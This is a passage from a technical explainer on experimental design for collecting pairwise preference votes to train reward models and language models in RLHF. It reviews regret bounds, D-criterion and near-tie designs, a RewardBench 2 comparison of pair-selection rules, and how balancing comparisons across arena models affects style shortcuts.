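*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) measures error by regret, the true reward lost on the worst prompt by picking the answer with the highest estimated reward. The paper gives a design with regret of order $d/\sqrt T$ for $T$ votes and $d$ features, ignoring logarithmic factors, and proves that no method can guarantee a better order. Doubling the number of features therefore takes about four times as many votes for the same guarantee.

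They also give an example in which the two best answers have almost the same features. Comparing those two is nearly useless, and comparing one of them with a worse but different answer is more informative. If a leaderboard's top models write alike and it mostly pairs them with each other, many of its votes may be of little use for training a reward model.

They also prove that if the organiser has to choose each pair before seeing the next prompt, and the prompts come in an unfavourable order, no method can guarantee that the regret falls towards zero. Visitors to an arena are unlikely to produce this worst case, but the theorem is a good reason to collect a pool of prompts before choosing pairs.

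Developers often skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the votes, a method called direct preference optimisation. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a design for this case. It minimises

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(F\,\Sigma^{-1}\right),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the chosen pairs and $F$ measures how strongly each weight affects what the trained model writes. This is the A-criterion with the important errors counted more heavily. They prove upper and lower bounds on the loss of the trained model, and both are proportional to this trace.

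In a simulation with 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, their loss was 4% to 44% lower than with the design of Mukherjee and colleagues. In other simulations, a rule that favoured answers the starting model was likely to write did worse than uniform sampling.

Han and colleagues also used 160,800 existing pairs from Anthropic's set of human votes to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. When they used only half or 60% of the pairs, an AI judge found the model's answers better with pairs chosen using the design than with an arbitrary selection. The test did not measure the accuracy of a reward model.

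### Updating the choice during training

A neural reward model learns its own features, so a design computed beforehand may be based on the wrong ones. *Reviving The Classics* therefore recomputes the design after every batch of votes, using the network's last layer as the features. The reward is a linear function of these features, so the formula for $M$ still applies.

The experiment compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's harmless and helpful datasets, with answers from three language models. Each round drew 500 prompts with ten answers each and selected between 125 and 1,000 of the 22,500 possible pairs. The preference labels came from existing reward models. Two versions of the D-criterion gave the most accurate rankings of new answers and the most stable results. They did better than choosing the pairs closest to 50–50, which ignores feature differences, or the pairs with the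 largest reward gaps, which ignores how predictable the label is. The D-criterion generally did better with smaller batches because the features were more up to date.

All the rules usually improved when votes could be between answers to different prompts. This raised the number of possible pairs from 22,500 to about 25 million, which gave far more combinations of features. But while a reward model can score any two answers, a person may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good recipe.

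Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the D-criterion has the wrong goal. If a reward model only has to predict which answer wins, a pair with an estimated gap of 3 ± 1 needs no more votes, while a pair at 0.2 ± 0.5 does. They therefore minimise the largest value of

$$\frac{\text{standard error of the reward gap}}{\text{size of the reward gap}}$$

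over all pairs, which puts the emphasis on near-ties. They report higher accuracy than existing methods on real and synthetic data, and better results when a reward model picks the best of several answers.

The best way to settle a near-tie is sometimes to collect votes on a different pair. With a single feature, the standard error and the gap are both proportional to $z$, so their ratio is the same for every pair. Minimising that ratio means estimating the feature's weight as precisely as possible, and the best pair for this is again the one in which one side wins 92% of the time. Settling near-ties and estimating the weights precisely lead to different designs only when there are several features.

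How much near-ties matter also depends on how the reward model is used. If it only picks one of two answers whose rewards differ by 0.1, confusing them lowers the reward by at most 0.1. Zhao and Jun object that measuring this loss covers only the best answer to each prompt and not the order of the rest, which also matters when the rewards guide further training.

Prompt routing sends each prompt to the model likely to answer it best, so it needs a score for each model that varies with the prompt. This places it between a leaderboard and a reward model. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) choose pairs of models by how uncertain their comparison is on the current prompt. They report that this takes significantly fewer votes than uniform sampling.

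### Random pairs against pairs of top answers

Melikidze and colleagues come closest to testing balanced pairing against the way arenas choose pairs. They had 30 open-weight models answer the UltraFeedback prompts, used different rules to choose one pair of answers per prompt, and trained a reward model on each resulting set. An AI judge supplied the preferences for all but one of the rules. The table shows the improvement on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models on which the untrained model scored 0.290. The researchers treat differences of at least 0.02 as significant.

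| Rule for choosing the pair | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 answers | 0.318 |
| One probably good and one probably bad answer (DRTS) | 0.312 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.297 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 0.287 |
| Random pair | 0.278 |
| Two probably strong answers, first method | 0.230 |
| Two probably strong answers, second method | 0.224 |
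| Same two models every time | 0.100 |

Choosing pairs at random splits the prompts almost evenly, with about 138 for each of the 435 pairs of models. Random pairs clearly beat both rules that favor two strong answers. Rules that favor a large gap between the two answers did best, as the 92% calculation suggests, although a neural network with many features is very different from a model with a single weight.

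The reduction in votes was smaller for reward models than for language models. Language models trained directly on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps were better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 well-chosen pairs to match training on the original full set.

The two rules for strong answers resemble an arena that favours its leading models, but they select answers by predicted quality, regardless of which model wrote them. An arena's voters are also people using their own prompts. None of these studies compares the accuracy of a reward model trained on a balanced sample of votes with that of one trained on an equally large arena-style sample. Researchers could run this test on Arena's public votes, using pairs of models that have enough votes. The fairest version would test both reward models on answers from models in neither sample.

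### What balance still protects

The rule with the worst result in the table always paired the same two Qwen models, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, and counted the larger model's answer as the winner without asking a judge. A reward model can fit such data perfectly by recognising which model wrote an answer, but that does not help it compare two answers from other models or identify a bad answer from the larger one. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor score to a lack of variety. The same data gave the best average result of all the rules when used to train a language model directly, so testing only that use could easily have missed the weakness.

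Even a correct vote may not show why the rater preferred an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL names Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that its information may be out of date. The user prefers GPT-4's answer, which is more accurate, longer and more cautious. If these three traits always occur together, no number of votes can show how much each one affects the preference.

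Comparing many pairs of models breaks up such combinations. Return to the four models and add accuracy as a second feature. A and B write prose and C and D use lists, while B and D are accurate and A and C are not. If both weights are small, 600 votes give these standard errors for each weight:

| Allocation | Standard error in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 100 votes on each of the six pairs | 17 |
| 500 votes on A–D, 20 on each other pair | 28 |
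| 600 votes on A–D | no separate estimates |
| 300 votes on A–D, 300 on B–C | 14 |

A–D is a poor pair to concentrate on because D has both advantages. Adding B–C, where the advantages point in opposite directions, gives the best design, but the organiser can only find it by knowing in advance which model has which features. If nobody knows this, the relabelling argument from leaderboards also applies, and no allocation over pairs of models has a better worst case under the D-criterion than the even split. In this example, the even split needs 50% more votes than the best design but avoids the much larger loss from guessing the features wrong.

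Balancing comparisons across models does not fully stop a reward model from using a model's style as a shortcut. Even when comparisons are split evenly, a model 200 Elo points stronger than all the others wins 76% of its votes, so a reward model can predict those votes with 76% accuracy just by recognising that model's style. Comparing two answers from the same model removes this shortcut, because whatever the model's answers have in common cancels out. Community Alignment and the later turns of PRISM use such same-model comparisons.

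*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a more direct remedy. Its developers trained a reward model on 82,000 pairs, including some in which a weaker model's good answer is preferred to a stronger model's bad one. They had to get the stronger model to write bad answers because the two answers in a pair would otherwise have been too easy to tell apart.

Generating answers costs little compared with collecting human votes, so an organiser can combine a design balanced over models with one based on answer features. The balanced design assigns two models to each prompt, and each model writes eight answers. The organiser then pairs one answer from each model, choosing from the 64 possible pairs the one whose feature differences the earlier data cover least. Every pair of models still meets equally often, and raters need not compare answers that are practically the same.
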